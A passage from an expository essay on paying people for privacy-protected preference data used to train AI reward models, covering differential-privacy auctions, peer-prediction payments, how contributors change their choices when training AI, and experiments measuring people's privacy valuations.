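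The proof then converts the population one person at a time. Each person starts indifferent with choice B. She first switches to choice A with valuation L, then returns to indifference while keeping choice A. Each step changes the probability of any result by less than 1/(6n). For 1,000 people there are 2,000 steps, each changing the probability by less than 1/6,000, so the total change is less than 1/3. But for an accurate mechanism, the probability of a count above 500 would have to rise by at least 1/3, from at most 1/3 at the start to at least 2/3 at the end.

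Nobody in the two populations being compared cares about privacy. The mechanism still fails on them because it must be designed to handle someone who does.

The buyer can get around this problem in one case, when the population is very large and nobody minds having an influence of the order of 1/n, where n is the population size. He can then pay everyone the same amount and use the answers of a small random sample. With 1,000 people out of a million, the typical error would be about 1.6 percentage points. However, he would have to pay all million people, and each would have to treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposure as a small, fixed harm, however much exposure would hurt her.

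### Paying a different price for each answer

In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) avoid the problem by not asking people for their valuations. They assume that the buyer knows how valuations are distributed among the people with each answer, but not any one person's valuation or answer. The buyer uses these distributions to write a contract that people with either answer are equally likely to accept.

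In the abortion example, suppose the buyer wants 60 percent of people to accept. Among those who prefer the disapproving answer, 60 percent have valuations below $240. Among the rest, 60 percent have valuations below $60. With ε at 0.1, the contract pays each seller $24 in the first group and $6 in the second. On average, 240 of the 400 people in the first group accept, and 360 of the 600 in the second. Because the proportions are equal, neither accepting nor refusing reveals anything about a person's answer, and the sellers are a fair sample. The buyer counts the disapproving choices, adds noise and divides by 0.6. By Fleischer and Lyu's formula, his estimate falls within 50 of the true 400 at least two-thirds of the time, and he pays an average total of $7,920.

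This works without any upper limit on valuations. If valuations are never negative, the expected bill is at most twice that of a buyer who already knew everyone's answer, needed no privacy protection and bought an equally large fair sample at a single price for each answer.

However, the guarantees hold only on average. Fleischer and Lyu also add noise to each seller's payment to stop outsiders from inferring her answer from it. In the example, this noise averages $180 in size, so almost half of the sellers would owe the buyer money. A platform could probably leave out the payment noise if it kept payments confidential, since it already knows the sellers' choices.

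This also depends on the distributions being right. If the valuations of the 400 run up to $480, only half of them accept $24, the estimate falls from 400 to 333, and acceptance reveals something too. To learn the distributions, a buyer would need honest valuations from people whose answers he already knew, which is the information he couldn't safely ask for. The distributions may not be stable either. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023), people asked to price their Facebook data gave valuations 37 to 53 percent lower when they were shown a price range of $0–50 instead of $50–100.

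Fleischer and Lyu's method is harder to apply to preference data. It can handle several questions at once by treating each combination of answers as a separate type of person, but ten comparisons already give 1,024 combinations, each with its own distribution to estimate. It also requires answers that the buyer can check. A medical record can show which payment a patient is due, but a contributor offered $24 for one choice and $6 for the other can simply pick the choice that pays $24.

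### Stopping people at random

Ligett and Roth drop the assumption that the buyer knows anything about valuations. Instead, they let the buyer approach random people with an offer, which people can refuse but can't avoid receiving.

As in the resolution of the paradox of differential privacy, a person who refuses loses nothing from the later use of other people's answers, but she may still lose something by refusing. People mind revealing their valuations only to the extent that this reveals their answers. She therefore loses nothing by refusing if valuations are unrelated to answers, but if the two are perfectly correlated, her refusal reveals as much as her answer would at the same ε.

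In each round, the buyer offers everyone in a new group the same price, then adds noise to the number who accept. If the noisy count is close enough to the size of the group, he stops and estimates the result from that round's answers. Otherwise he raises the price by a fixed percentage, say 15 percent, and starts another round. Ligett and Roth call this the "Harassment Mechanism".

To keep the error within 10 percentage points, the buyer uses an ε of 0.1 for the decision and 0.1 for the answer, and stops once about 98.75 percent of a group accepts. In the abortion example, this means paying each person $77.50, which is enough for someone with a valuation of $387.50 to accept. Only about 12 in 1,000 people would still refuse, so the selection bias is small, and the buyer would estimate that about 39 percent prefer the disapproving answer.

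The main drawback is the cost. The first round takes 10,000 people, and later rounds are somewhat larger. Even a final round of only 10,000 people would cost about $765,000 at $77.50 each, and the buyer must also pay everyone who accepted in earlier rounds, although he doesn't use their answers. Ligett and Roth didn't try to keep the groups small, so a real buyer could probably manage with fewer people. They show that, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the accuracy, the cost grows only slightly faster than it would for an all-knowing buyer who must offer everyone the same price.

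The method is not individually rational in the usual sense. A woman who refuses $77.50 in the example has still shown the researcher which answer she prefers, and gets nothing for it. The published count hides her refusal from everyone but the researcher. Some people will accept less than their full cost because refusing would also expose them. Ligett and Roth regard this as harmless to the survey, since it only increases participation, but it means that part of the pressure to answer comes from the harm of declining.

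This way around the theorem fits preference data best. A chatbot company can show an offer to random users, who can't avoid seeing it, and record who closes the window. The result would describe its users rather than the public. A platform like Outlier is less suitable because its contractors have already chosen to sign up. They also return for more work, so they could learn to refuse early offers and wait for better ones, whereas Ligett and Roth's researcher never asks anyone twice.

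### When one answer is known to be the sensitive one

Nissim and colleagues' own solution is for questions where everyone agrees which answer is sensitive. People want to hide a positive HIV result, for example, and those who have one probably value their privacy more. Nissim and colleagues assume that people mind revealing a high valuation only because it makes the sensitive answer seem more likely.

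The administrator sets a budget B and a value of ε, and asks each of n people for her valuation v. If a person's v is at most B/(2εn), he uses her true answer and pays her B/n. If it is higher, he records the harmless answer for her, whatever her real one is, and pays her nothing. Then he publishes the count of sensitive answers with noise added.

Suppose the disapproving answer in the abortion example is the sensitive one, the budget is $40,000 and ε is 0.1. Each person with a valuation of up to $200 gets $40. A woman who prefers the disapproving answer and bids $350 adds nothing to the count, and neither does someone who prefers the approving answer. Nobody who sees the result can tell the two apart, so she loses nothing and needs no payment. The mechanism is individually rational for everyone, however high their valuations.

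The mechanism is truthful only for people below the threshold. For them, the $40 payment is twice the most they could lose. FairQuery is truthful only if a person loses exactly v times ε, but Nissim and colleagues treat that amount as an upper limit. Nobody knows how far below the limit a person's real loss lies, so the payment is doubled to outweigh any change in that loss that a lie could cause. People above the threshold may lie, but this can only make the count more accurate, because the administrator then uses their real answers.

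This protection biases the estimate. In the example, the administrator records the approving answer for 200 people who prefer the disapproving one, so he finds that 20 percent prefer the disapproving answer instead of 40. Leaving those people out would give him 25 percent, which is closer. A reward model trained on the altered choices would put the approving answer 1.39 points ahead. The buyer knows the direction of the error, and it is small if few people with the sensitive answer are above the threshold. He can't remove it by adjusting the budget to the bids. Nissim and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees on which answer is sensitive, no mechanism with finite payments can be individually rational, truthful for people indifferent to privacy, and accurate for every set of valuations.

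Abortion is a poor fit for this method because which answer is dangerous depends on where a contributor lives and who knows her. Suppose a woman in a strongly religious town prefers the approving answer, fears for her job if anyone finds out, and bids $350. The administrator records the approving answer, which is her real one. Had she preferred the disapproving answer and bid $50, the count would have been one higher. So although she is not paid, the result reveals a little about the view she wanted to hide.

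The administrator could choose the sensitive answer separately for each region, but a contributor may fear her family's reaction to one answer and her employer's reaction to the opposite one. The method is even harder to apply to a whole preference record of the kind that Cho and Sun protect, because a prompt about someone's own antidepressants has no obvious harmless replacement. It would suit a simpler question, such as whether a contributor has ever had treatment for depression.

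### What a buyer could still do

The theorems rule out an auction that asks each person for her valuation, fully compensates her for what both her bid and her answer reveal, and still gives a useful estimate on a finite budget whatever the valuations are. A buyer who wants representative data but can't afford the people with the highest valuations has to accept some bias or let some people lose privacy without full compensation.

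The buyer can still reduce this leak considerably, most simply by posting a price instead of asking for bids. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem, paying users not to withdraw their data from a trained model. The company announces one rising price for everyone, and users decide how much data to leave in, so the company doesn't need to estimate how much anyone values their privacy. A refusal can still be revealing, but it shows only that the price was too low for that person, whereas a bid reveals an exact number.

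Refusals reveal less when they are rare or have many possible causes. A buyer could raise the price until nearly everyone accepts, as Ligett and Roth suggest, at least on the few projects where bias would matter most. The buyer could also mix comparisons about abortion with others about pasta and spreadsheets and set one price for the batch, so a refusal wouldn't show which topic prompted it. An independent intermediary could make the offers and tell the developer only roughly how many people refused.

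Letting people choose their own ε would bring the problem back, because insisting on 0.01 when others accept 1 is also revealing. *How to Balance Privacy and Money through Pricing Mechanism* (2017) assumes that these choices are public and unrelated to how sensitive the data is. *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy* (2026) distinguishes a model in which everyone's ε is public from one in which ε is private as well as the data. A buyer can avoid the issue by giving everyone the same ε, which, going by Cyffers and Ziani's results, would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

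None of these steps makes the answers themselves reliable. Nissim and colleagues assume that a trusted database already holds everyone's answer. Ligett and Roth guarantee only that a person gains very little by lying when nobody can check her answer, and with preference data she may also gain very little by telling the truth.

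## Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

The auctions described so far discourage people from lying about how much they value their privacy, but they assume that someone can check people's answers, as a hospital can with a blood test. Nobody can check which of two answers about abortion Nadia really prefers, so a buyer could compensate her in full for revealing a preference she made up.

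### Careless, guarded and strategic answers

Some contributors click at random to save time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and paying people who supply preference data, argues that unmonitored contributors will do this even when they mean no harm. Random clicks pull the result towards an even split. Suppose 69 percent of people prefer answer B, but a fifth of contributors click at random. About 65 percent of the choices then favour B, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.63 instead of 0.80. Randomised response at an ε of 2.2 would have the same effect, but the developer would know how many choices were false and could correct for them.

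Others give a false answer to protect themselves. In the earlier abortion example, 400 of 1,000 people preferred the disapproving answer. If a quarter of them report preferring the approving one, the buyer counts 30 percent for the disapproving answer instead of 40, and the reward model scores the approving answer 0.85 points higher instead of 0.41. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the false answers all favor the same side.

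A contributor may also pick the answer she wants the model to give other people. Nadia might like blunt advice herself but choose the gentle version because teenagers will use the chatbot. Her choice doesn't show what she likes, although she isn't hiding anything and the developer may want this kind of judgment.

### Paying people to predict their peers

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well her answer predicts someone else's. It works only if her preference is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone thinks that either 20 or 60 percent of contributors prefer the disapproving answer, and that the two cases are equally likely. If Nadia prefers the disapproving answer, the 60 percent case seems more likely to her, and by Bayes' rule she puts the chance that a random peer does too at 1/2. If she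 prefers the approving answer, she puts the chance that a peer prefers the disapproving one at only 1/3.

The buyer can do the same calculation. He treats a report of "disapproving" as a forecast of 1/2 and a report of "approving" as a forecast of 1/3, and pays for the forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that pays most on average to people who forecast what they really believe. Under the Brier rule, a forecast q earns 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the peer reports "disapproving" and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if he doesn't. Multiplied by $9, the payments are:

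| Nadia's report | Peer reports "disapproving" | Peer reports "approving" |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Approving | $1.00 | $7.00 |

If Nadia prefers the disapproving answer, she expects to earn $4.50 by being honest and $4.00 by lying. If she prefers the approving one, she expects to earn $5.00 by being honest and $4.50 by lying. In both cases she expects 50 cents more for being honest, as long as her peer is honest too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie.

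The scheme does less to discourage carelessness. Someone who never reads the answers and always reports "approving" earns $4.60 on average, while an honest reader earns $4.80, so reading both answers earns only 20 cents more. The buyer can increase this difference by multiplying all the payments, but that also raises the total bill.

### Adding privacy

These payments also leak. If Nadia's peer reports "approving" and receives $1, he knows that she reported "disapproving". Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, designed a version that prevents this by comparing each person with a noisy total instead of with one peer:

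1. Each person reports an answer or stays out. The buyer records "approving" for anyone who stays out.
2. He counts the "disapproving" reports and adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε.
3. For each person, he works out the noisy share of "disapproving" reports among everyone else.
4. He pays her by a rescaled Brier rule, according to how well her report forecast that share.
5. He publishes the noisy share for the whole group.

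The ε privacy guarantee covers the published result and everyone else's payments. It can't cover Nadia's own payment, because that payment has to depend on her answer to give her a reason to be honest.

Moderate noise does little harm to the incentive, because the payment changes in a straight line with the share and the noise averages out. If the noise is large compared with the group, however, the noisy share often falls below 0 or above 100 percent. The buyer has to cut it off there, which brings the two forecasts closer together and weakens the incentive. People who stay out or lie are a bigger problem, since their effect doesn't average out. If they make up a proportion α of the group, they can shift the expected share by up to α. The buyer makes up for this by raising the stakes. He multiplies the Brier payments by

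β / (2Δ² − 4αΔ)

where Δ is the gap between the two forecasts and β is the least an honest person should expect to earn. In the example Δ is 1/6. If everyone is honest, the multiplier is 18β. If 5 percent are not, it is 45β. At 8.3 percent the formula divides by zero, so no stakes are high enough.

Ghosh and colleagues choose a threshold valuation high enough that at least a proportion 1 − α of people very probably fall below it, and set β to ε times that threshold. They prove that there is then an equilibrium in which everyone below the threshold takes part and answers honestly, whatever people above it do. The impossibility theorems don't apply because the buyer never asks for valuations and doesn't promise to compensate the people who most mind losing privacy.

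Suppose 1,000 people take part, with ε at 0.1 and α at 5 percent. With the valuations from the earlier abortion example, a threshold of $380 is high enough, so β is $38. The published share falls within about 9 percentage points of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. If everyone is honest, the expected payment is $66.50 per person, about six times the average privacy cost of $11.

The actual payments vary widely around that average. If 60 percent prefer the disapproving answer, those who reported it receive about $124 each, and those who honestly reported the approving one owe about $86. If only 20 percent prefer the disapproving answer, they owe about $105 each when they report it honestly. Ghosh and colleagues define payments as never negative, but their formula allows negative ones. The buyer could prevent them by adding about $105 to every payment, which would keep honesty more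 profitable than lying but raise the average to about $170.

As in MinCostAuction, ε can shrink in proportion as the number of people grows, so the total paid for privacy stays about the same. The total even falls towards zero if people care only about how much the actual result changes an observer's beliefs about them. But with a million contributors, β in the example would be about 4 cents, and nobody would read two long answers carefully for that. The buyer would have to pay for effort separately.

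Contributors also have to meet demanding conditions. They must share the buyer's beliefs about how opinion might divide, expect nearly everyone else to be honest, and not mind risk. They must also keep their own payments secret and trust whoever runs the survey, which on a platform like Outlier is the company that already holds their identity papers.

### Honest minorities

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. The assumption is especially unrealistic for values. In the payment table above, anyone who thinks fewer than about 42 percent of her peers will report "disapproving" expects to earn more by reporting "approving", whichever answer she prefers. Suppose Nadia prefers the disapproving answer but is sure only 30 percent of contributors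 agree with her. She expects $4.50 for telling the truth and $5.20 for lying.

If a diner finds a restaurant noisy, she has some evidence that other diners will too. But someone who has held an unpopular view on abortion for twenty years already knows that most people around her disagree, so her own opinion doesn't change her forecast of theirs. If everyone knew exactly how opinion was divided, the two forecasts would be identical and Δ would be zero. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, makes the general point that when a person's own information doesn't help predict the reports she is scored against, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

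The buyer could limit the comparison to people like Nadia, because her views would predict theirs better. But then he would have to know her religion or politics before he asked her anything.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If all contributors always report "approving", each gets $7 instead of an average of $4.80, and anyone who reports "disapproving" gets only $4.50. They don't have to read anything, and their reports reveal nothing about them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that people who coordinate could settle on an equilibrium like this. They think honesty is the likely outcome when people can't coordinate, but contractors who trade accounts in WhatsApp groups could agree on what to report. According to *Theorist Toolbox*, later methods, including robust versions of the Bayesian truth serum, address this weakness. These methods also ask people to predict how others will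 answer, which gives the buyer another clue about what they think themselves.

### Choosing answers to train a model

Peer prediction can't detect when everybody changes their answers in the same direction, because the answers still agree. Experiments suggest that people change their choices when they know a model will learn from them. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites this case and tests whether ordinary paid participants also change their choices.

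The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI, and reminded them in every round with a webcam icon and a line of text. They told the control group nothing about training.

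In the first experiment, with 217 people, some trained an AI that they expected to play against later for higher stakes. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group, but about as many fair ones. The difference in rejections of unfair offers was modest, about a third of a standard deviation going by the reported test. The people training an AI might have been teaching it to make them better offers later, so the second experiment, with 339 people, added a group whose AI would play only against others. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face their own AI. Both training groups differed from the control group by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

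Fairness cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if the computer drew that round, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues say people might behave differently if more money were at stake. Still, a bonus of a few cents for honest answers could easily be too small to outweigh a contributor's wish to influence the model.

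*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). When participants came back two or three days later and heard that they were no longer training an AI, they still played as they had during the training, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The shift appeared even without the webcam icon, so a feeling of being watched probably doesn't explain it.

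It is less clear why people do this. Kool told the university that participants may not have been thinking about the future and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject bad offers. A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this explanation. In its three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them money and taught the AI to accept such offers.

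Whether this makes the data worse depends on what the developer wants. Treiman told GovTech that people training a self-driving car might drive unusually carefully, and that the car could then be dangerous in a city where everyone runs yellow lights. But a developer building a tactful chatbot may prefer people's considered judgment to their habits. Participants in the ultimatum game mostly agreed on what fairness required, but they wouldn't agree about abortion, and contributors with opposing views could each shift their choices toward what they consider right.

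### Reading the consent notice

A buyer who pays people for privacy has to tell them what they are selling, which may change the data they provide. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tried to separate the effects of consenting to AI training, knowing about it, and reading how it works. Participants again played the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, some could decide whether their choices would train an AI, and some could open a page explaining how the data would train it for future participants.

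Most people opted in, and most didn't read the page. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, detailed and brief notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes the data only when people engage with it. The evidence for this is weakened by the fact that people chose whether to read the information. Those who care most about fairness may be more likely both to read a notice and to reject a bad offer. The conclusion still fits the earlier experiments, where a reminder in every round was hard to ignore.

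If it is right, a single dataset can mix answers from people who know they are training a model, such as Outlier's contractors, with answers from chatbot users, most of whom probably never think about it. A developer who pools their choices, or who starts explaining privacy payments to users halfway through a project, could mistake the effect of what people were told for a difference in values. The developer could at least record who saw which notice and whether they opened it, but that would mean storing more information about them.

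### Paying for quality

*How Humans Help LLMs* recommends that developers first build a system to monitor contributors and then design payments around it. Platforms often use the scores from such a system to pay a bonus above some cut-off or suspend contributors below one, which can undo the incentive to be honest. In the payment table, someone who prefers the disapproving answer always scores $4.50 if she is honest, but scores $7 half the time if she lies. If the platform pays a bonus only for scores above $5, she can earn it only by lying, which works half the time.

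In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to score answers so that, whatever the cut-off, an honest person is at least as likely as a liar to reach it. They found that no existing mechanism guarantees this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible answers. Their mechanism would also suit contributors who dislike risk.

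Developers who ask for whole rankings need a different method. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck, 2026) proposes paying each person according to how many pairs she and a random peer rank the same way. Two people who rank four answers make six pairwise comparisons each. If they agree on five and disagree on one, their score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, honest rankings give the best chance of clearing any cut-off. They also tested the method on artificial data and a real dataset of sushi preferences. In the classical models they cover, people's rankings vary at random around one underlying order. That seems reasonable when people rank four summaries by clarity, but on a moral question it would mean treating a sincere minority as people who had made mistakes.

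Work on buying whole datasets mostly avoids the problem. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction for institutions that sell data to language-model developers. The auction divides each seller's asking price by a quality score and by an estimate of how much the data would improve the model, then buys from the lowest result upwards until the budget runs out. A seller asking $1,000 with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 gets a result of 2,500 and ranks behind one asking $1,500 with two scores of 0.9, whose result is about 1,850. The quality score measures things a program can check, such as typos, variety and how recent the data is, so a file full of guarded answers about abortion could get a perfect score.

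### What the checks reveal

To check a contributor's answers, a platform has to link them to her. It might give her the same comparison twice, include questions with known answers, or track how often she agrees with others. All of these need a lasting record under one identity, which also lets an observer combine many weak clues about her politics or faith. Low agreement may mean that she is clicking at random or that she belongs to a small religious denomination. If she thinks the platform will suspend her for disagreeing, she has a new reason to hide what she believes.

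Payments can reveal a contributor's answers even if nobody sees the answers themselves. In the payment table, $4.50 always means "disapproving", and $1 or $7 always means "approving". A platform can make the answers harder to infer by paying one weekly total for many comparisons, but it still knows the separate amounts.

Randomising answers on the contributor's own computer makes checking much harder. Suppose a careful person gets 90 percent of test questions right and a random clicker gets 50 percent. The platform can tell them apart with about a dozen questions, with a 5 percent risk of mistaking either one for the other. If the computer randomises every answer at ε = 1, the careful person's score drops to about 69 percent, and the platform needs about 75 questions. Answering that many weakens her privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 75.

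That matters less if the test questions are harmless. A platform can check whether Nadia is paying attention by asking which of two recipes leaves out the flour, and leave her answers on abortion randomised and unchecked. It could keep the test results and tell the developer only that she passed. This would catch most careless contributors with little loss of privacy, but it wouldn't show whether she was honest about abortion. The developer can more easily reduce her reason to lie about it than catch her lying. At an ε of 0.01, someone with a valuation of $400 risks at most about $4 by telling the truth, so a small reward for honesty could be enough.

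## What people ask for their privacy in experiments

The auctions assume that Nadia has a privacy valuation, a number that she knows and that doesn't change with how the buyer words the offer. An auction like FairQuery can make it safe for her to report that number, but only if she has one. Experiments on what people want for their privacy have produced very different results, sometimes for the same data and the same sum of money.

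### Asking price, willingness to pay and concern

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A person's asking price is the least she would accept to give up her data. Her willingness to pay is the most she would pay to keep it private. Her stated concern is how much she says privacy matters to her in a survey, with no money at stake.

Let u(w, p) be how well off she is with wealth w and privacy p. Her asking price a and her willingness to pay b then satisfy

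u(w + a, less privacy) = u(w, more privacy)

u(w − b, more privacy) = u(w, less privacy)

The amount a person would accept to give up her privacy can differ slightly from the amount she would pay to get it, because someone who already has her privacy is in effect a little richer than someone who must buy it. In standard theory, this difference is trivial when only a few dollars are at stake.

A contributor who can refuse will keep her data if the offer is below her asking price, so the buyer has to meet that price. Willingness to pay is relevant when a company will use someone's data unless she acts, as with a chatbot user who could keep her data out of training by moving to a more expensive plan. If the two amounts were nearly equal, the buyer could measure whichever was easier.

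### The same two gift cards

The amount people ask to give up privacy is far from equal to the amount they will pay to keep it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, offered $10 and $12 gift cards to women leaving two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh, supposedly as thanks for filling in a survey. The researchers would link purchases made with the $12 card to the shopper's name, but not those made with the $10 card. Some women were given one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

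| How the researchers made the offer | Women who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the anonymous card, then offered a swap | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Let her choose, describing the anonymous card first | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Let her choose, describing the tracked card first | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Gave her the tracked card, then offered a swap | 6 of 62 (10%) |

About half the women who started with the anonymous card refused to sell their anonymity for $2, while only one in ten of those who started with the tracked card bought anonymity for the same price. Differences in wealth can't explain this gap, since every woman left with one of the same two cards. The shoppers also understood the task, since almost 96 percent took the anonymous card when it was worth $12 and the tracked one $10.

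Acquisti and colleagues put the average asking price at 5.47 times the average willingness to pay, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. Their figure is rough because they tested only one price and assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. They favor loss aversion as the explanation for the gap, meaning that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The marketing scholar Shane Frederick suggested to them that sellers may also name high prices to show that their dignity is not for sale.

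A buyer who estimates a budget from people's willingness to pay for privacy may set it too low. In the earlier MinCostAuction example, a count among 1,000 people cost about $7,600. If those valuations had come from a survey of willingness to pay, and asking prices were 5.47 times as high, the buyer would actually have to pay over $41,000.

### Small offers and large demands

Six years before the gift-card study, *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) compared selling personal information with paying to protect it in a laboratory experiment. The researchers sat 47 people, mostly students, facing one another in a conference room, gave them a quiz and recorded their weight. Each participant then made two decisions for real money. In one, they could accept a payment to let the experimenter read out either their quiz score or their weight to the room. In the other, they could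 pay to stop the experimenter from reading out the other fact. The sum was $1 in some sessions and 25 cents in others.

Across the sessions, four of the 47 students refused to sell their information and one paid to protect it. Everyone offered 25 cents accepted. The same students then named hypothetical prices, which were much higher for selling their information than for protecting it.

| Information to be read out | Average asking price | Average willingness to pay |
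|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | $7.06 | $0.80 |
| Weight | $31.80 | $0.80 |
| Favourite holiday destination | $6.00 | $0.00 |
| Number of past sexual partners | $2,291 | $12.10 |

The averages overstate the gap between most students' two prices. For sexual partners the median gap was only $6, and the spread of the answers implies that one student demanded about $100,000, which accounts for almost all of the average. On the quiz score, 15 of the 47 students named a price that contradicted the choice they had just made, and ten of those 15 had been deciding whether to sell. Some had evidently accepted $1 or 25 cents and then said they would need more.

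The prices look even stranger next to the auction by Huberman and colleagues, in which people asked for an average of $74.06 to reveal their weight. Grossklags and Acquisti point out that those bidders were older and may have taken a cue from the $100 limit on bids. The average is also statistically questionable, because Huberman's team assigned random values between $100 and $2,000 to the roughly 5.5 percent of bidders who wanted more than $100. If the average includes those values, they contribute about $58 of the $74.

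A field experiment found even less interest in paying for privacy. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) let people buy DVDs from two online shops that differed only in that one asked for more sensitive data. Almost all buyers chose that shop when it was one euro cheaper, and they split evenly between the two when prices were equal.

Many buyers may have given up the data for a euro because they valued it at less than that. The even split is harder to explain, because anyone who minded at all should have picked the shop that asked for less data. Perhaps the buyers didn't notice the difference. Acquisti and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsai and others in which shoppers paid moderate premiums for better privacy protection only when the information about it was prominent. If the DVD buyers didn't notice, we can infer little from their choices about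 what they would have asked for had someone openly offered to buy their data.

### Disliking disclosure and fearing what follows

Many of the mall shoppers who explained why they chose the anonymous card wrote that they didn't want to be tracked or linked to their purchases. Only one mentioned safety. They seem to have disliked disclosure itself, regardless of the consequences.

In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Tesary Lin of Boston University separates this dislike from fear of the consequences. An intrinsic preference is a taste for keeping something to oneself. An instrumental preference is the loss a person expects because of what the recipient will do with the information. She shares when

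payment > intrinsic cost + expected loss from how the recipient uses the data

Suppose Nadia values keeping her income private at $2, and also thinks a shop will charge her $3 more once it knows her income. She would want more than $5 to reveal it. If she expected a $3 discount instead, she would reveal it for nothing.

To separate intrinsic from instrumental privacy preferences, Lin ran an experiment in two stages. Participants first answered a market-research survey that included questions about their income, children, ethnicity and plans to buy digital devices. She then asked whether they would share each answer with a fictitious smartwatch maker. Every answer they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. For some participants, the reward did not depend on what the answers were, so the company could not treat them differently and any reluctance to share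 was intrinsic. For others, the chance of winning also rose if the answers showed a high income or an intention to buy, and fell if they showed the opposite. The difference in sharing between these groups measured the instrumental preference. Lin could also see what participants withheld, because the first stage had already recorded their answers.

Without a reward, the share of people who gave an answer ranged from 29 percent for information about their children to 50 percent for gender. A reward worth about 33 cents per answer raised this to between 53 and 70 percent. Lin's main estimates come from the participants who shared nothing unless they opted in. Their average intrinsic asking price was $0.14 for gender, $1.87 for income, $2.37 for information about children and $10.34 for all nine items together.

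Paying everyone the average price wouldn't buy a representative dataset, because people who mind sharing more would refuse. To get 97.5 percent of people to share, the firm would have to pay each person $3.82 for income alone and $29.72 for all nine items. The $29.72 is the sum of the high prices for the separate items, so a single offer for the bundle could probably be lower, unless the same people are the most reluctant about every item.

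The instrumental results are less certain. Lin concludes that people correctly understood how their answers affected their chances of winning. Her estimate for income matches the true effect of two percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 4.0, so the data are a very weak test of her conclusion.

Lin then calculated how much a smartwatch maker could pay for data it used to set prices. With only the answers customers shared for free, the firm would lose $1.44 in profit per customer, or about 27 cents per missing answer. Most asking prices were far higher, so buying from everyone would lose money. But about 60 percent of the lost profit came from training the pricing model on incomplete data, and a model trained on some customers can set prices for the rest. By Lin's figures, the firm could profitably buy full profiles from up to 7 percent of its customers, or about 3 percent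 if each profile cost $29.72.

Each contributor's judgments help train a reward model that improves the answers everyone gets. This is a reason to pay a small random sample well instead of paying everybody a little, provided the sample is large enough to train a good model.

Lin's division also supports Zhang, Beltran and Liu's objection that many people want payment for handing over their data, however well the buyer protects it. The simple cost of v times ε covers only instrumental costs. If Nadia also hates anyone collecting her views on depression, her asking price would be closer to c + vε, where c is a fixed amount that doesn't shrink as the buyer adds noise. The fixed part can be the larger one in a large project. With 10,000 people, MinCostAuction paid each seller about 78 cents, so if each also wanted a fixed $1, the bill would more than double, and stronger differential privacy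 wouldn't reduce that dollar. Lin didn't vary ε, so it is unknown how much of people's dislike would remain under a strong privacy guarantee.

### What chatbot users would pay

The best evidence on money and chatbot privacy is a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Participants saw six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in price, whether people would review the conversations, whether the company would train on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

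If people choose a plan without human review as often as an otherwise identical plan that has human review and costs $11.20 less, then avoiding review is worth $11.20 to them. Zou estimates the value of each feature by dividing its effect on choices by the effect of a one-dollar difference in price.

| Feature avoided | Value per month | Value for tasks that aren't sensitive | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
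|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

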